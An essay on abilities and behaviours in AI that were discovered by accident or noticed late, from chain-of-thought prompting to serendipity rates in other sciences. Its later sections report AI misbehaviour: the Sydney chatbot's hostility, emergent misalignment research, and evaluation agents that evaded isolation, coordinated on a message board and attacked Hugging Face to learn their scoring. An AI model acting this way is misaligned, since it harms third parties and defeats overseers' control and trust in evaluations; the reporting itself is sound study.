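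Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* preserves some of the contemporary record. It includes screenshots from the video-game board of 4chan, an anonymous forum, in which players put their questions to Holo, a wolf goddess from Japanese novels. Another player got Lilly, a character from a visual novel, to do arithmetic. The directory gives only the year for these, but dates two posts by a Twitter user, kleptid, to 17 July 2020. In one, kleptid reports that GPT-3 could also loop through candidate answers and check each one.

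The story reached a general audience only in April 2026, when The Atlantic published Reisner's *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning*. Lara Translate's summary of the article, *The Strange Origin of AI's 'Reasoning' Abilities*, paraphrases one player's explanation that a system built from human language gives sensible answers if you talk to it like a person.

The screenshots and posts are a year and a half older than the famous 2022 papers, but many accounts still date the discovery to 2022. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), for example, describes chains of thought as "half-discovered, half-devised in 2022".

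The most detailed early write-up is Zach Robertson's *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* (2020). Robertson used AI Dungeon to add up the list 9, 3, 4, 5. One copy of the model removed the first number and returned the rest, and another kept a running total (9, 12, 16, 21). In the final run, Robertson had to retry twice because the model produced something other than an answer.

The process was not smooth. At one stage the model added 455 and 38, incorrectly got 483, and wrote that it had remembered to carry. After some coaching it got two similar sums right, then gave 1,241 as the total of 115 and 23. Robertson admits nearly giving up several times. A reader with a paid account pasted in the same opening question and got a vague reply, and another commenter suspected that in demonstrations like this the human does much of the work when writing the prompt. That criticism has some force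 here, since Robertson was the one who split the job between two copies of the model. The players who simply told a character to explain the sum came closer to what later papers tested.

This helps explain how OpenAI missed the ability. It was patchy and took patience to draw out, whereas a standard benchmark gives the model one prompt and scores the answer. Gwern argued at the time that a good output proves a model has some knowledge, but a bad one doesn't prove that it lacks it, because a different prompt might have worked.

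### Why writing the steps helps

Gwern's explanation starts with how errors multiply. If a model gets each step right with probability *P*, it solves an *n*-step problem with probability *P*ⁿ. At 90 per cent per step, it solves a five-step problem 59 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent, 95 per cent of the time. Asking for one small step at a time makes each step easier, which raises *P*. In a small model *P* is too low for this to help much, which may be why the trick worked only in large ones.

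A transformer can also do only a limited amount of computation at once, because it passes each token through a fixed number of layers before producing the next token. If it answers immediately, all the work has to fit into that one pass. Writing out intermediate results lets it read them back and continue from there, so the text serves as working memory. The documents that models train on rarely show every step of the arithmetic, which Gwern suggests is why models didn't write out the steps unless prompted.

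The players were right that writing out steps improves a model's answers, but the steps may not show how the model reached them. Quanta Magazine describes work from Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University in which replacing correct reasoning text with wrong or irrelevant text did not reduce performance on a formal task. A team from Northeastern and Berkeley found that 30 to 60 per cent of the steps in some open models had very little effect on the answer. Kambhampati thinks the text works more like mumbling to jog one's memory than like a record of reasoning.

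### Twenty months to a benchmark

Ling, Yogatama and colleagues had already trained networks in 2017 to write out a rationale for algebra problems before choosing an answer. In 2020, people found that a general model would do this when asked, even though nobody had trained it to.

Researchers repeatedly rediscovered step-by-step reasoning. In February 2021 Reynolds and McDonell published *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, which recommended a sentence telling the model to split the problem into steps. That October, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems with written solutions. Their 6-billion-weight model's accuracy dropped from 20.6 per cent when it was trained to write out full solutions to 5.2 per cent when it was trained to give only final answers. In November, Nye and colleagues at Google trained models to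 use a "scratchpad" for intermediate results.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, published in January 2022 by Wei, Wang and colleagues, also at Google, made the technique famous. They left the model's weights unchanged, put eight worked examples in the prompt, and compared prompts with and without the working. A later version of the paper added PaLM, Google's new model with 540 billion weights. With the working included, PaLM's score on GSM8K rose from 17.9 per cent to about 58 per cent. Models below roughly 100 billion weights gained little or got worse, often writing fluent steps that made no sense.

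Wei and colleagues also checked duller explanations. Perhaps the model just benefited from producing more tokens, so they had it write a row of dots before the answer. That didn't help. Nor did putting the reasoning after the answer, which ought to have worked if the examples only reminded the model of relevant facts. (A New York University team later got dots to work, but only in models it had trained to use them.)

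In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (May 2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues removed even the examples and added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question. Accuracy rose from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4 to 40.7 per cent on GSM8K. The sentence Reynolds and McDonell had published 15 months earlier scored 72.2 per cent on MultiArith, while "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5 per cent, slightly below the result with no added sentence. The main model was a later relative of GPT-3 with extra training in following instructions, so these numbers don't show exactly what the 2020 model could have done with the same sentence.

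| Date | Step | Time since the GPT-3 paper |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2020 | OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper | – |
| 17 July 2020 | First firmly dated posts on step-by-step prompting | 7 weeks |
| February 2021 | Reynolds and McDonell recommend splitting problems into steps | 8½ months |
| October 2021 | Cobbe and colleagues measure the value of written steps in a trained model | 17 months |
| November 2021 | Nye and colleagues publish scratchpads | 18 months |
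| January 2022 | Wei and colleagues test worked examples in the prompt | 20 months |
| May 2022 | Kojima and colleagues test a single added sentence | 24 months |
| September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1, its first reasoning model | 51 months |

Andy Matuschak's note *Chain-of-thought reasoning* (2024) counts 19 months between the GPT-3 and chain-of-thought papers and treats the case as a warning, because the model was much more capable than anyone had thought at its release. The count is about right, but the note's claim overlooks the AI Dungeon players, who found step-by-step reasoning seven weeks after the GPT-3 paper, and less than seven weeks after Dragon came out.

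Chain of thought is a late-noticed ability rather than an accidental discovery because, although players found it through play, the model had finished training and could already do it. The length of the delay depends on what counts as noticing. Someone documented the ability within two months of the paper, but for nearly a year and a half after that, a forecaster who read only published benchmark results would have had no figure for it.

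Whether the gamers influenced the researchers is unclear. On one account, the idea stayed within a small circle around AI Dungeon for a long time, and AI would have advanced faster if the labs had picked it up sooner. On another, asking a model to show its working is what anyone tries when they want it to do mathematics, and people inside the labs had often discussed it independently of 4chan. The second seems more likely for OpenAI, given what Cobbe and colleagues had measured by October 2021. If it's right, the public delay overstates how long the companies didn't know about the technique, and outside forecasters knew less than the people whose models they were forecasting.

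### Building it on purpose

After 2022, little of the progress in step-by-step reasoning was accidental. *Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024*, a history of the technique, traces it from prompting to training. In 2022, a method called STaR had a model write solutions, kept the ones that reached the right answer, and trained the model on those. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared rewarding each step with rewarding only the result. OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* followed in 2023 with 800,000 human judgements of individual steps. By August 2024, Snell and colleagues had shown that letting a model compute for longer on a question could beat using a model with 14 times as many weights.

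OpenAI released o1 the next month. OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning on its chain of thought. In this method, the model writes a long attempt at a problem, the system checks the result, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely. This works well for mathematics and code because a computer can easily check the results. The model produced steps by default, so users no longer had to ask for them, and it could use more tokens on harder problems.

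Much of what current models can do seems to depend on writing out their reasoning. In a 2026 paper, Woodruff and colleagues estimate that frontier models have a time horizon of about three minutes when they can't write out any reasoning.

Another claim of accidental discovery came in January 2025, with the Chinese company DeepSeek and its model R1-Zero. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, one that had only been pretrained, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. The reward depended on the final answer and the format. During training, the model's score on a competition mathematics exam rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent, and its solutions grew much longer. It began to check its work and go back over earlier steps. In one solution it stopped partway through an equation, wrote "Wait, wait", and started again. DeepSeek called this an "aha moment" and presented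 it as behaviour that nobody had programmed in.

Nobody had rewarded reflection as such, but *Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024* collects several findings that suggest it was less new than it seemed. Researchers at Sea AI Lab sampled answers from a range of open base models, including Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, before any reinforcement learning. They found the same self-correction, though it often failed to lead to a right answer. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek's own base model also produced such passages.

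A team at Tsinghua University went further and tested whether the training adds any ability at all by letting the base model and the trained model try each problem many times. The trained model did better on a single try, but given enough tries, the base model caught up and often solved more of the problems. A model that solves a problem 5 per cent of the time will almost certainly solve it at least once in a hundred attempts. This evidence suggests that the training mostly makes the model more likely to do what it could already do occasionally.

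Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, gained 21 points on a standard test after training with rewards given at random rather than for right answers. Training with correct rewards raised its score by about 29 points. This suggests the model already had considerable ability that training could easily bring out. However, other model families didn't respond to random rewards in the same way, so the result may reflect Qwen more than reinforcement learning in general.

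This makes the "aha moment" another ability that was noticed late, at least as a behaviour, though DeepSeek was aiming for the higher scores. It is less clear that the Tsinghua result applies to newer systems. The team studied open models from 2025 with fairly modest amounts of reinforcement learning, and many attempts at a problem with a numerical answer will include some lucky guesses. In May 2026, Quanta Magazine reports, an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a well-known open question in mathematics, in one shot. It is hard to believe that a base model would have produced that proof in any number of attempts that people could feasibly check.

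### What a forecaster could have known in mid-2020

In the summer of 2020, forecasters had quite good information about in-context learning. The GPT-3 paper plotted in-context learning performance against model size for eight models, and the curve showed no sign of flattening. Extending the curve would have been reasonable and broadly right.

There was no curve for step-by-step reasoning, but the same paper contained a clue. GPT-3 added two-digit numbers perfectly, yet it solved only 21.3 per cent of problems like 6 + (4 × 8), which need two easy operations on single digits. If it could do each operation 95 per cent of the time, writing them out separately should have given about 90 per cent. A careful reader could have noticed that GPT-3 did single operations much better than combined ones, and asked what would happen if it worked through them one at a time, as schoolteachers ask pupils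 to do. From the middle of July, the reader could have bought a Dragon subscription and tried it.

Even knowing that the scores were too low, the forecaster couldn't have known by how much. Robertson's transcripts show that the original model was unreliable even with patient coaching, and nobody had a larger one to test. The forecaster also couldn't have known from GPT-3 that reinforcement learning would later work so well on written reasoning.

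Extrapolation could mislead even people who knew that steps mattered. Cobbe and colleagues' models wrote out full solutions to the GSM8K problems, and accuracy rose slowly with size. In October 2021 they extended that trend, calling the extrapolation naive, and estimated that reaching 80 per cent by the same method would take a model with 10¹⁶ weights, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 92 per cent with a few worked examples in the prompt.

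## Which other abilities and behaviours turned up unplanned?

Users found other abilities in GPT-3 before its makers did, besides step-by-step reasoning. In February 2023 Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic and former vice president of research at OpenAI, told a conference that OpenAI had learned from a user's tweet that the model could build websites in JavaScript. "You have to deploy it to a million people", he said, before you discover some of what it can do. *Microsoft's AI chatbot is going off the rails* (De Vynck, Lerman and Tiku, 2023) reported the remark in The Washington Post, and The Day reprinted the article as *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*.

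### Abilities that users found first

Amodei also said that while OpenAI was still training GPT-3, it found two abilities it hadn't anticipated, speaking Italian and writing Python code. Those count as accidental discoveries, whereas the ability to build websites was noticed late. Amodei didn't name the user, but it was probably Sharif Shameem, who on 13 July 2020 posted a demonstration of GPT-3 turning plain descriptions of a web page into working code. If so, the ability was noticed about a month after OpenAI opened the model to outside developers on 11 June.

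The evidence that nobody planned this is Amodei's own account. In *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), he recalls that only between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the text OpenAI scraped from the web was Python, that nobody had worked to make the model good at it, and that the result "really surprised me". His account deserves some caution because he was recalling events from three years earlier to support an argument that bigger models were bound to work.

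The ability was also weak. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues at OpenAI reported that GPT-3 solved none of 164 short Python problems. Codex, a model they had trained further on public code, solved 28.8 per cent. The unplanned ability gave OpenAI a hint, but most of the skill came from the deliberate training that followed.

Chess is a less clear example because of what was in the training data. In September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continues text instead of holding a conversation. Within days a programmer, Grant Slatton, reported that it played chess at a rating of about 1800, the level of a strong club player, when given the record of a game in standard notation and left to supply the next move. Mathieu Acher, a computer scientist in Rennes, then ran hundreds of games against chess programs and put the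 rating at about 1750, with an illegal move in 16 per cent of games. OpenAI's chat models, including the generally stronger GPT-4, were much more erratic.

OpenAI may have trained the model on selected chess games, though many people thought it had learned to play from web text. In December 2023, an OpenAI paper on a different subject, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, mentioned that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games, and only those between players rated 1800 or higher, so someone at OpenAI had evidently chosen them with care. The paper doesn't report the same for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but that model's rating is suspiciously close to the cut-off. If OpenAI did train it on those games, the public noticed the ability late and OpenAI may not have been surprised.

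The journalist Kelsey Piper was looking for the ability she found. One of her private tests for new models is to paste in her own unpublished writing and ask who wrote it. Models usually gave flattering wrong answers, according to a post of 17 April 2026 reproduced in SFist's *Writer Discovers Claude Opus Can Identify Her From 125 Words* (2026). In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, Piper reports that Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of a draft about a Ukrainian television series. ChatGPT guessed another columnist, Matt Yglesias, and Google's Gemini guessed the blogger Scott Alexander.

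Piper checked the result by using a private mode with no stored information about her, having a friend repeat the test on his own computer, and running it again through the API. Claude also recognised her writing in a school progress report, a film review, a college application essay from 15 years earlier and, after about 500 words, part of a fantasy novel. ChatGPT got the review and the essay right too, but the reasons the models gave were often nonsense.

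Piper's tests show that Claude names her when she is the author, but they provide much less evidence about how often it names her by mistake. When she tried messages from a friend who publishes little, Claude got the author wrong, and one of its guesses was Piper. A reader suggested that Claude might favour her because she is known for playing this guessing game. The obvious control is to give Claude unpublished drafts by similar columnists and count how often it names her. In *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, justismills thinks the alarm is overdone because the well-known results concern well-known writers. Piper agrees that people with little public writing under their own names are safe for now.

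Nothing suggests that Anthropic was aiming for this, so it counts as a late-noticed ability. The delay lasted only days because Piper had written the test in advance and ran it on each new release.

### Findings about the networks themselves

Some surprises concern how networks work in general. The best known is that adversarial examples, which are pictures altered too slightly for people to notice, can fool an image classifier. Christian Szegedy and colleagues at Google published this in late 2013, in the paper that introduced the term.

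In a 2017 lecture at Stanford, Ian Goodfellow said his co-author Szegedy had wanted to understand what networks look for in a picture. Szegedy kept a trained network's weights fixed and gradually changed the pixels in a picture of something else so that the network would classify it as an aeroplane. He expected to see wings or sky appear, but the network's classification changed while the picture still looked the same.

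*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) gives a simple reason. Suppose a classifier's score for an answer is a weighted sum of the pixel values, and someone shifts every pixel by a tiny amount *ε*, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. The score rises by

*ε* × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|)

A colour picture 224 pixels square holds 150,528 numbers. If a linear classifier's weights are about 0.01 in size, shifting every number by 0.007 in the direction that raises a class's score adds about 10.5 to that score, which is enough to change almost any decision. In "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", a shift of that size took a real network from 58 per cent confidence in "panda" to 99 per cent confidence in "gibbon".

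Adversarial attacks work on simple linear classifiers, so the weakness must have existed for decades before 2013. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, says few people cared because image classifiers made so many ordinary mistakes until about 2013 that one more was uninteresting. He also notes that Battista Biggio and colleagues found such attacks at about the same time as Szegedy's group and published first. Szegedy's group found them by accident, but Biggio's worked on computer security and was trying to fool classifiers, so the field would probably have had the finding by 2014 anyway. Researchers were still working on the theory behind it this year, in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

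OpenAI's sentiment neuron was a smaller surprise in a planned project. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network for a month to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They chose reviews because they hoped the network would learn a useful representation of sentiment, meaning whether a review is favourable. To test this, they fitted a simple classifier to the network's 4,096 internal units, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful units to zero.

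OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) describes a sentiment classifier that used surprisingly few of the 4,096 units in a text-generating network. The team then found that one unit held nearly all the information about sentiment. That unit alone classified film reviews with 92.30 per cent accuracy, against 92.88 per cent for all 4,096. When the team fixed it at a positive or negative value while the network generated reviews, the reviews came out mostly favourable or unfavourable, respectively.

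OpenAI says it was "very surprised" that the network had learned such a readable feature and that predicting characters had been enough to teach it the concept of sentiment. The team had set out to test whether prediction could teach such concepts, so only the single unit, which they found soon after training, clearly counts as an accidental discovery. The result led the company to conclude that training big predictors on a lot of data might be a good general approach. Radford went on to lead the work on the first GPT models.

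Double descent has the longest history of the cases here and is the least clearly accidental. According to textbooks, a model's errors on new data fall as it gains adjustable weights, then rise because it begins to fit noise. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), by Mikhail Belkin and colleagues, showed that errors can fall a second time with still more weights. In simple linear models, errors peak when the number of weights equals the number of training examples.

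A model with one training example shows why. Suppose the right answer is always 0, but the single measurement wrongly reads 1. If the model multiplies one input by one weight, and the input is 0.1 in that example, the weight has to be 10. On a new example where the input is 1, the model predicts 10. Now add a second input with its own weight, and suppose that input was 1 in the training example. Many pairs of weights fit, and the smallest pair is about 0.1 and 0.99. With those weights, the model predicts about 1.1 on a new example where both inputs are 1. The larger model still fits the bad measurement exactly, but its error on the new example is much smaller. Ordinary training methods tend to favour small weights like these.

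Belkin and colleagues suggested in 2018 that earlier researchers had overlooked double descent. Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020) dispute that in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*. Vallet and colleagues showed it experimentally in 1989 by varying the amount of data, Opper and colleagues proved a first theoretical result in 1990, and Duin plotted very similar curves from real data in 2000. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) adds that the 2018 paper itself cites some earlier sightings in neural networks. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that the effect is neither special to neural networks nor puzzling, because simple linear models reproduce it and decades-old theory explains it.

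So 29 years passed between the first known sighting and the name. One reason may be that the peak is easy to miss. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) reports that stopping training early removed the peak in its experiments. Early stopping also hid grokking. The peak also shows up only when researchers test many closely spaced model sizes. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) says its experiments seem to show the peak in several plots, though they were not designed to find it.

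The 1989 sighting of double descent may have been a side observation, but the 2018 result was closer to a planned one. Engineers already used enormous networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly, and Belkin and colleagues set out to explain why these networks worked. Their result came too late to start the move to large models, which was already under way.

### Behaviour nobody wanted

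Microsoft launched a chatbot for its Bing search engine in February 2023. Within about a week, users had drawn out a hostile personality that called itself Sydney. It told Marvin von Hagen, a student in Germany, that he was a threat to its security, and told a New York Times columnist that it was in love with him.

An early tester had already reported this behaviour. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney* describes a post on a Microsoft forum, from the company's testing in India, in which she complained that the chatbot had called her "irrelevant and doomed". The customer service representative who replied didn't seem to know what she was talking about. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, covers the same complaint, made in November 2022, nearly three months before the launch. Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge,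 said he hadn't known that early testers had such problems.

Another executive, Yusuf Mehdi, told public radio that with a million testers the company had "absolutely" expected a few things to go wrong (WRKF, 2023). Microsoft still had to limit the length of conversations afterwards, so it probably hadn't expected this particular failure. Sydney is an odd case of a late-noticed behaviour, because a tester had already described it in a forum post, but the report never reached anyone who could act on it.

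Emergent misalignment came out of research on whether models can accurately report how training has changed them. In early 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues had trained models to write insecure code and were asking them to describe themselves. The answers suggested that training had changed more than the models' coding, so the team began testing the models on unrelated subjects.

The resulting paper, *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025), used 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. After extra training on these, OpenAI's GPT-4o sometimes praised dictators, gave dangerous advice or said that AI should enslave people. On eight questions that the team had picked partly because they produced striking answers, it responded this way 20 per cent of the time, while the original model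 never did. On a wider set of 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent.

Models trained on secure code did not develop the behaviour, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for a class on computer security. The implied intention to harm the user therefore seems to have been the cause. OpenAI researchers later found a pattern inside the model that corresponded to a toxic character and drove much of the behaviour. Training on a few hundred examples of good conduct was enough to reverse it.

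This is the best-documented accident in the catalogue, because the team checked whether anyone else had expected the result. Before publishing, they showed AI safety researchers a list of possible findings that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising, which is much better evidence than anyone's memory of what they had expected. GPT-4o behaved this way only after the team gave it extra training, so the case is an accidental discovery rather than a behaviour that had gone unnoticed in the released model.

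In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), researchers told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it write long lists of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on the lists alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student answered owls more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before this training. When the teacher was misaligned, the student gave misaligned answers nearly 10 per cent of the time, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

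The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. A linear model shows why. Its output is *w*·*x*, where *w* is the list of weights and *x* is the input. The teacher has weights *w* + *d*, where *d* is the change that gave it its trait. If the student starts at *w*, its output differs from the teacher's by *d*·*x*, and training moves its weights by a small multiple of (*d*·*x*)*x*. The part of that step along *d* is proportional to (*d*·*x*)², which is never negative, so copying the teacher on any input moves the student towards the trait, or at least not away from it. This isn't guaranteed for a student that starts from different weights. The paper proves a version of this for neural networks.

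The paper calls the effect surprising, but its experiments deliberately test whether traits can pass through unrelated data, so it is only a tentative entry among the accidental discoveries. The effect still matters to anyone who relies on filtering, because reading the lists would not have revealed the preference for owls.

In the most recent case, in July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with a large number of AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a real platform for sharing AI models, apparently mostly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

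The evaluation was meant to measure hacking skill, and the isolation is good evidence that nobody intended the agents to work together. A test of a single agent could not have revealed this behaviour. METR had documented it by the following month, so it is best classed as an accidental discovery.

| Case | What people sought | What they found | Time unnoticed | Evidence that it was unplanned | Class |
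|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double descent (1989, named 2018) | In 2018, an explanation of why huge networks work | Errors can fall a second time as models grow | 29 years from first sighting to name | Weak; the 2018 paper was looking for an explanation | Accidental discovery at most in 1989 |
| Adversarial examples (2013) | What networks look for in pictures | Invisible changes alter the answer | Probably decades | Goodfellow's account; Biggio's group found them on purpose | Accidental discovery |
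| Sentiment neuron (2017) | A useful representation of sentiment | One unit holding nearly all of it | Short | OpenAI's account at the time | Accidental discovery |
| GPT-3's code (2020) | A better text predictor | Python, then websites | None for Python; about a month for websites | Amodei's later recollection | Accidental discovery (Python); late-noticed ability (websites) |
| Sydney (2023) | A search assistant | Hostility in long chats | Nearly three months from first complaint to wide notice | Parakhin said he was unaware | Late-noticed behaviour |
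| Chess (2023) | A model that follows instructions | Club-level play | Days, for the public | Doubtful, since OpenAI selected chess games for GPT-4 | Late-noticed ability, if OpenAI didn't know |
| Emergent misalignment (2025) | Whether models can describe their own training | Insecure code led to broad misconduct | None in the released model | Survey of researchers before publication | Accidental discovery |
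| Subliminal learning (2025) | Whether traits pass through unrelated data | They do, between copies of one model | Unclear | Weak; the paper calls it surprising | Accidental discovery, tentatively |
| Identifying an author (2026) | A better general assistant | Claude names Piper from 125 words | Days | Earlier models failed the test; no sign of a plan | Late-noticed ability |
| Agents' message board (2026) | A measure of hacking skill | Agents coordinated without permission | Weeks at most | OpenAI had meant to isolate them | Accidental discovery |

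None of the ten is an overshoot, partly because when progress that someone wanted comes early, people tend to describe it as a success rather than an accident.

### Advances that people planned

Much of modern AI went to plan, but a list of surprises leaves that out. A team at Google wanted a translation system that was faster to train, and the transformer was the result. Earlier networks had to finish processing each word in a sentence before starting the next. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues described a network that compares all the words in a sentence with one another at once. It set a new record for translating English into German after three and a half days of training on eight processors. The team also announced plans to try the design on images, audio and video, though they may not have foreseen chatbots.

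Learning from human feedback was just as deliberate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues set out to train systems on goals that are hard to write as a formula. They had people watch pairs of short clips and say which was better, trained a second network to predict those choices, and used its predictions as the reward. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, and its testers preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those of the original with 175 billion. Amodei, one of the method's inventors, notes that later versions went into ChatGPT.

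In Amodei and Midha, Amodei recalls that some people looked at GPT-2's poor translations and saw only a bad translation bot. His group bet that performance would keep improving with model size, and spent money on scaling up. GPT-3's ability to write Python was an unplanned result of that deliberate scaling.

### Stories that failed on checking

The story of a simulated drone that learned to kill its operator, reported around the world in 2023, was a thought experiment, according to the US Air Force colonel who told it. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who ran AI testing for the Air Force, told a London conference that May that the drone had turned on its operator because the operator kept calling off its strikes. He then told the organisers that he had misspoken and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation.

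A month earlier, the American television programme 60 Minutes had said that a Google AI program taught itself Bengali, a language it wasn't trained to know. James Manyika, a Google executive, said on air that after very little prompting it could translate all of Bengali. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, looked up the paper on PaLM, apparently the model in question. Bengali made up 0.026 per cent of its training data. PaLM was trained on 780 billion tokens, so about 200 million of them were Bengali.

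PaLM may still have learned surprisingly well from so small a share of its training data. Amodei was similarly struck by how well GPT-3 learned Python, although he estimated that Python's share was between 4 and 40 times as large, based on OpenAI's later look through the data.

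## How often is progress accidental?

Nobody seems to have published a systematic count of accidental discoveries in deep learning. Estimates for other sciences range from about 6 per cent to 70 per cent, mostly because researchers counted different things.

### Counts from other sciences

In 1996 Campanario examined 205 commentaries in which researchers explained how their highly cited papers came about. According to *Serendipity in the Sciences* (McCay-Peet and Wells, 2017), a commentary counted if the researchers had reached their goal by accident or had found something unrelated to the original project. Seventeen commentaries, or 8.3 per cent, met one of these criteria. Cases where researchers reached their goal by accident would fail Walpole's condition, so the share of findings that nobody was looking for is probably smaller. Only 1 or 2 per cent of the commentaries use the word "serendipity",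 so a keyword search would have missed most of the cases.

A 2016 survey of more than 3,000 researchers put the rate of accidental progress at 17 per cent. Ross and colleagues take that figure from *Tales of the Unexpected* (Herbert, Plume and colleagues, 2022), a working paper from the publisher Elsevier. A survey can include accidents that were never published, but its results depend on what researchers remember and what they count as luck.

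Drugs are easier to count, because there is a list of them. Hargrave-Thomas (2012), in *Serendipity in anticancer drug discovery*, found that chance played a part in discovering 84 of the 1,437 drugs on the market, or 5.8 per cent. Of these, 31 followed a laboratory incident and 53 came from observations of patients. Including the 263 chemical derivatives of those 84 drugs raises the share to 24.1 per cent. For cancer drugs alone, the figure with derivatives is 31 of 88, or 35.2 per cent, which is probably the source of the 33 per cent that Ross and colleagues quote. According to Philippidis, writing in Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News, only 13 of the original 84 were cancer drugs, so the cancer figure without derivatives is about 15 per cent. Philippidis also notes that the list omits chlorpromazine, a schizophrenia drug that another author had counted as a chance discovery.

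Alexander Krauss's *Predictable serendipity* (2026), published in *Scientometrics*, is the largest study of famous discoveries. It covers more than 750 and reports a serendipitous moment in about one in six. According to the blog post *Serendipity Revisited* (2026), the sample consists of all 533 discoveries that won a Nobel Prize between 1901 and 2022, plus landmark discoveries taken from textbooks and lists of the hundred greatest scientists.

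Other estimates are higher. *Scientific Creativity*, a review of how discoveries arise, cites analyses in which about 25 per cent of discoveries relied on chance in some significant way. *How to enhance your chances of serendipitous research discoveries*, a Times Higher Education article sponsored by Elsevier, gives a figure as high as 50 per cent, but attributes it only to "some observers".

Excluding that last figure and the derivatives, the counts fall between about 6 and 25 per cent. This agreement is weaker than it looks, because all of these studies start from successes and they count different things: drugs, highly cited papers and Nobel Prizes.

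The 70 per cent comes from comparing research grants with the papers they led to. Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpectedness in medical research*, used about 91,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health, which labels each grant with the diseases and research areas it covers. They trained a program on the grants to assign the same labels to papers, then ran it on about 1.25 million grant-paper pairs. In 70 per cent of pairs, the paper had at least one label that its grant lacked. Merging labels that mean nearly the same thing, such as "tobacco" and "tobacco smoke and health", reduced this to 58 per cent.

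If a grant is labelled "diabetes" and "obesity" and one of its papers is also labelled "kidney disease", the study counts that extra label as unexpected, even if the researchers had meant to look at kidneys all along. Aslan and colleagues acknowledge that what they call unexpected may not have surprised the investigators. They measure how far research spreads beyond its official subject. Only 13 per cent of papers had no label in common with their grant. That is closer to what people usually mean by finding something else, and the figure happens to fall within the range of the other studies.

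Their comparison is more useful for testing whether planning suppresses unexpected findings. Grants that answered a specific call from the funder were about 4 percentage points more likely to produce a paper with a new label. Looking only at the most cited papers barely changed the results.

### Does a new instrument explain the surprise?

Krauss's main claim is that most lucky discoveries happen when somebody uses a powerful new tool for the first time and sees something they weren't looking for. An improved microscope revealed cells, a discharge tube revealed X-rays, and a new spectrograph detected the first planet outside the solar system. The discovery tends to follow soon after the tool, and other researchers with the same tool could have made it. On this account, luck affects who makes a discovery much more than whether anyone makes it.

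This is plausible, but the sample can't show how reliably new tools lead to discoveries, because it leaves out the new instruments that revealed little. Having the tool isn't always enough either. Yaqub notes that Röntgen found X-rays while preparing to recreate effects that William Crookes had already documented. McCay-Peet and Wells describe how Lewis Thomas and Aaron Kellner each injected rabbits with a plant enzyme and saw the animals' ears flop, but only Thomas followed it up and made a discovery relating to rheumatic fever.

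A change in library rules gave researchers a way to test who benefits from chance exposure. North American libraries used to shelve journals alphabetically by title, except that a journal with an organisation's name in its title was shelved under the organisation. The Journal of the American Medical Association was therefore among the As, near the American Midland Naturalist. New rules dropped the exception, which moved the journal to the Js. Universities made the change at different times between 1979 and 1989, and the timing had nothing to do with their scientists' research. Scientists who went to fetch a familiar journal then found it beside journals they didn't know.

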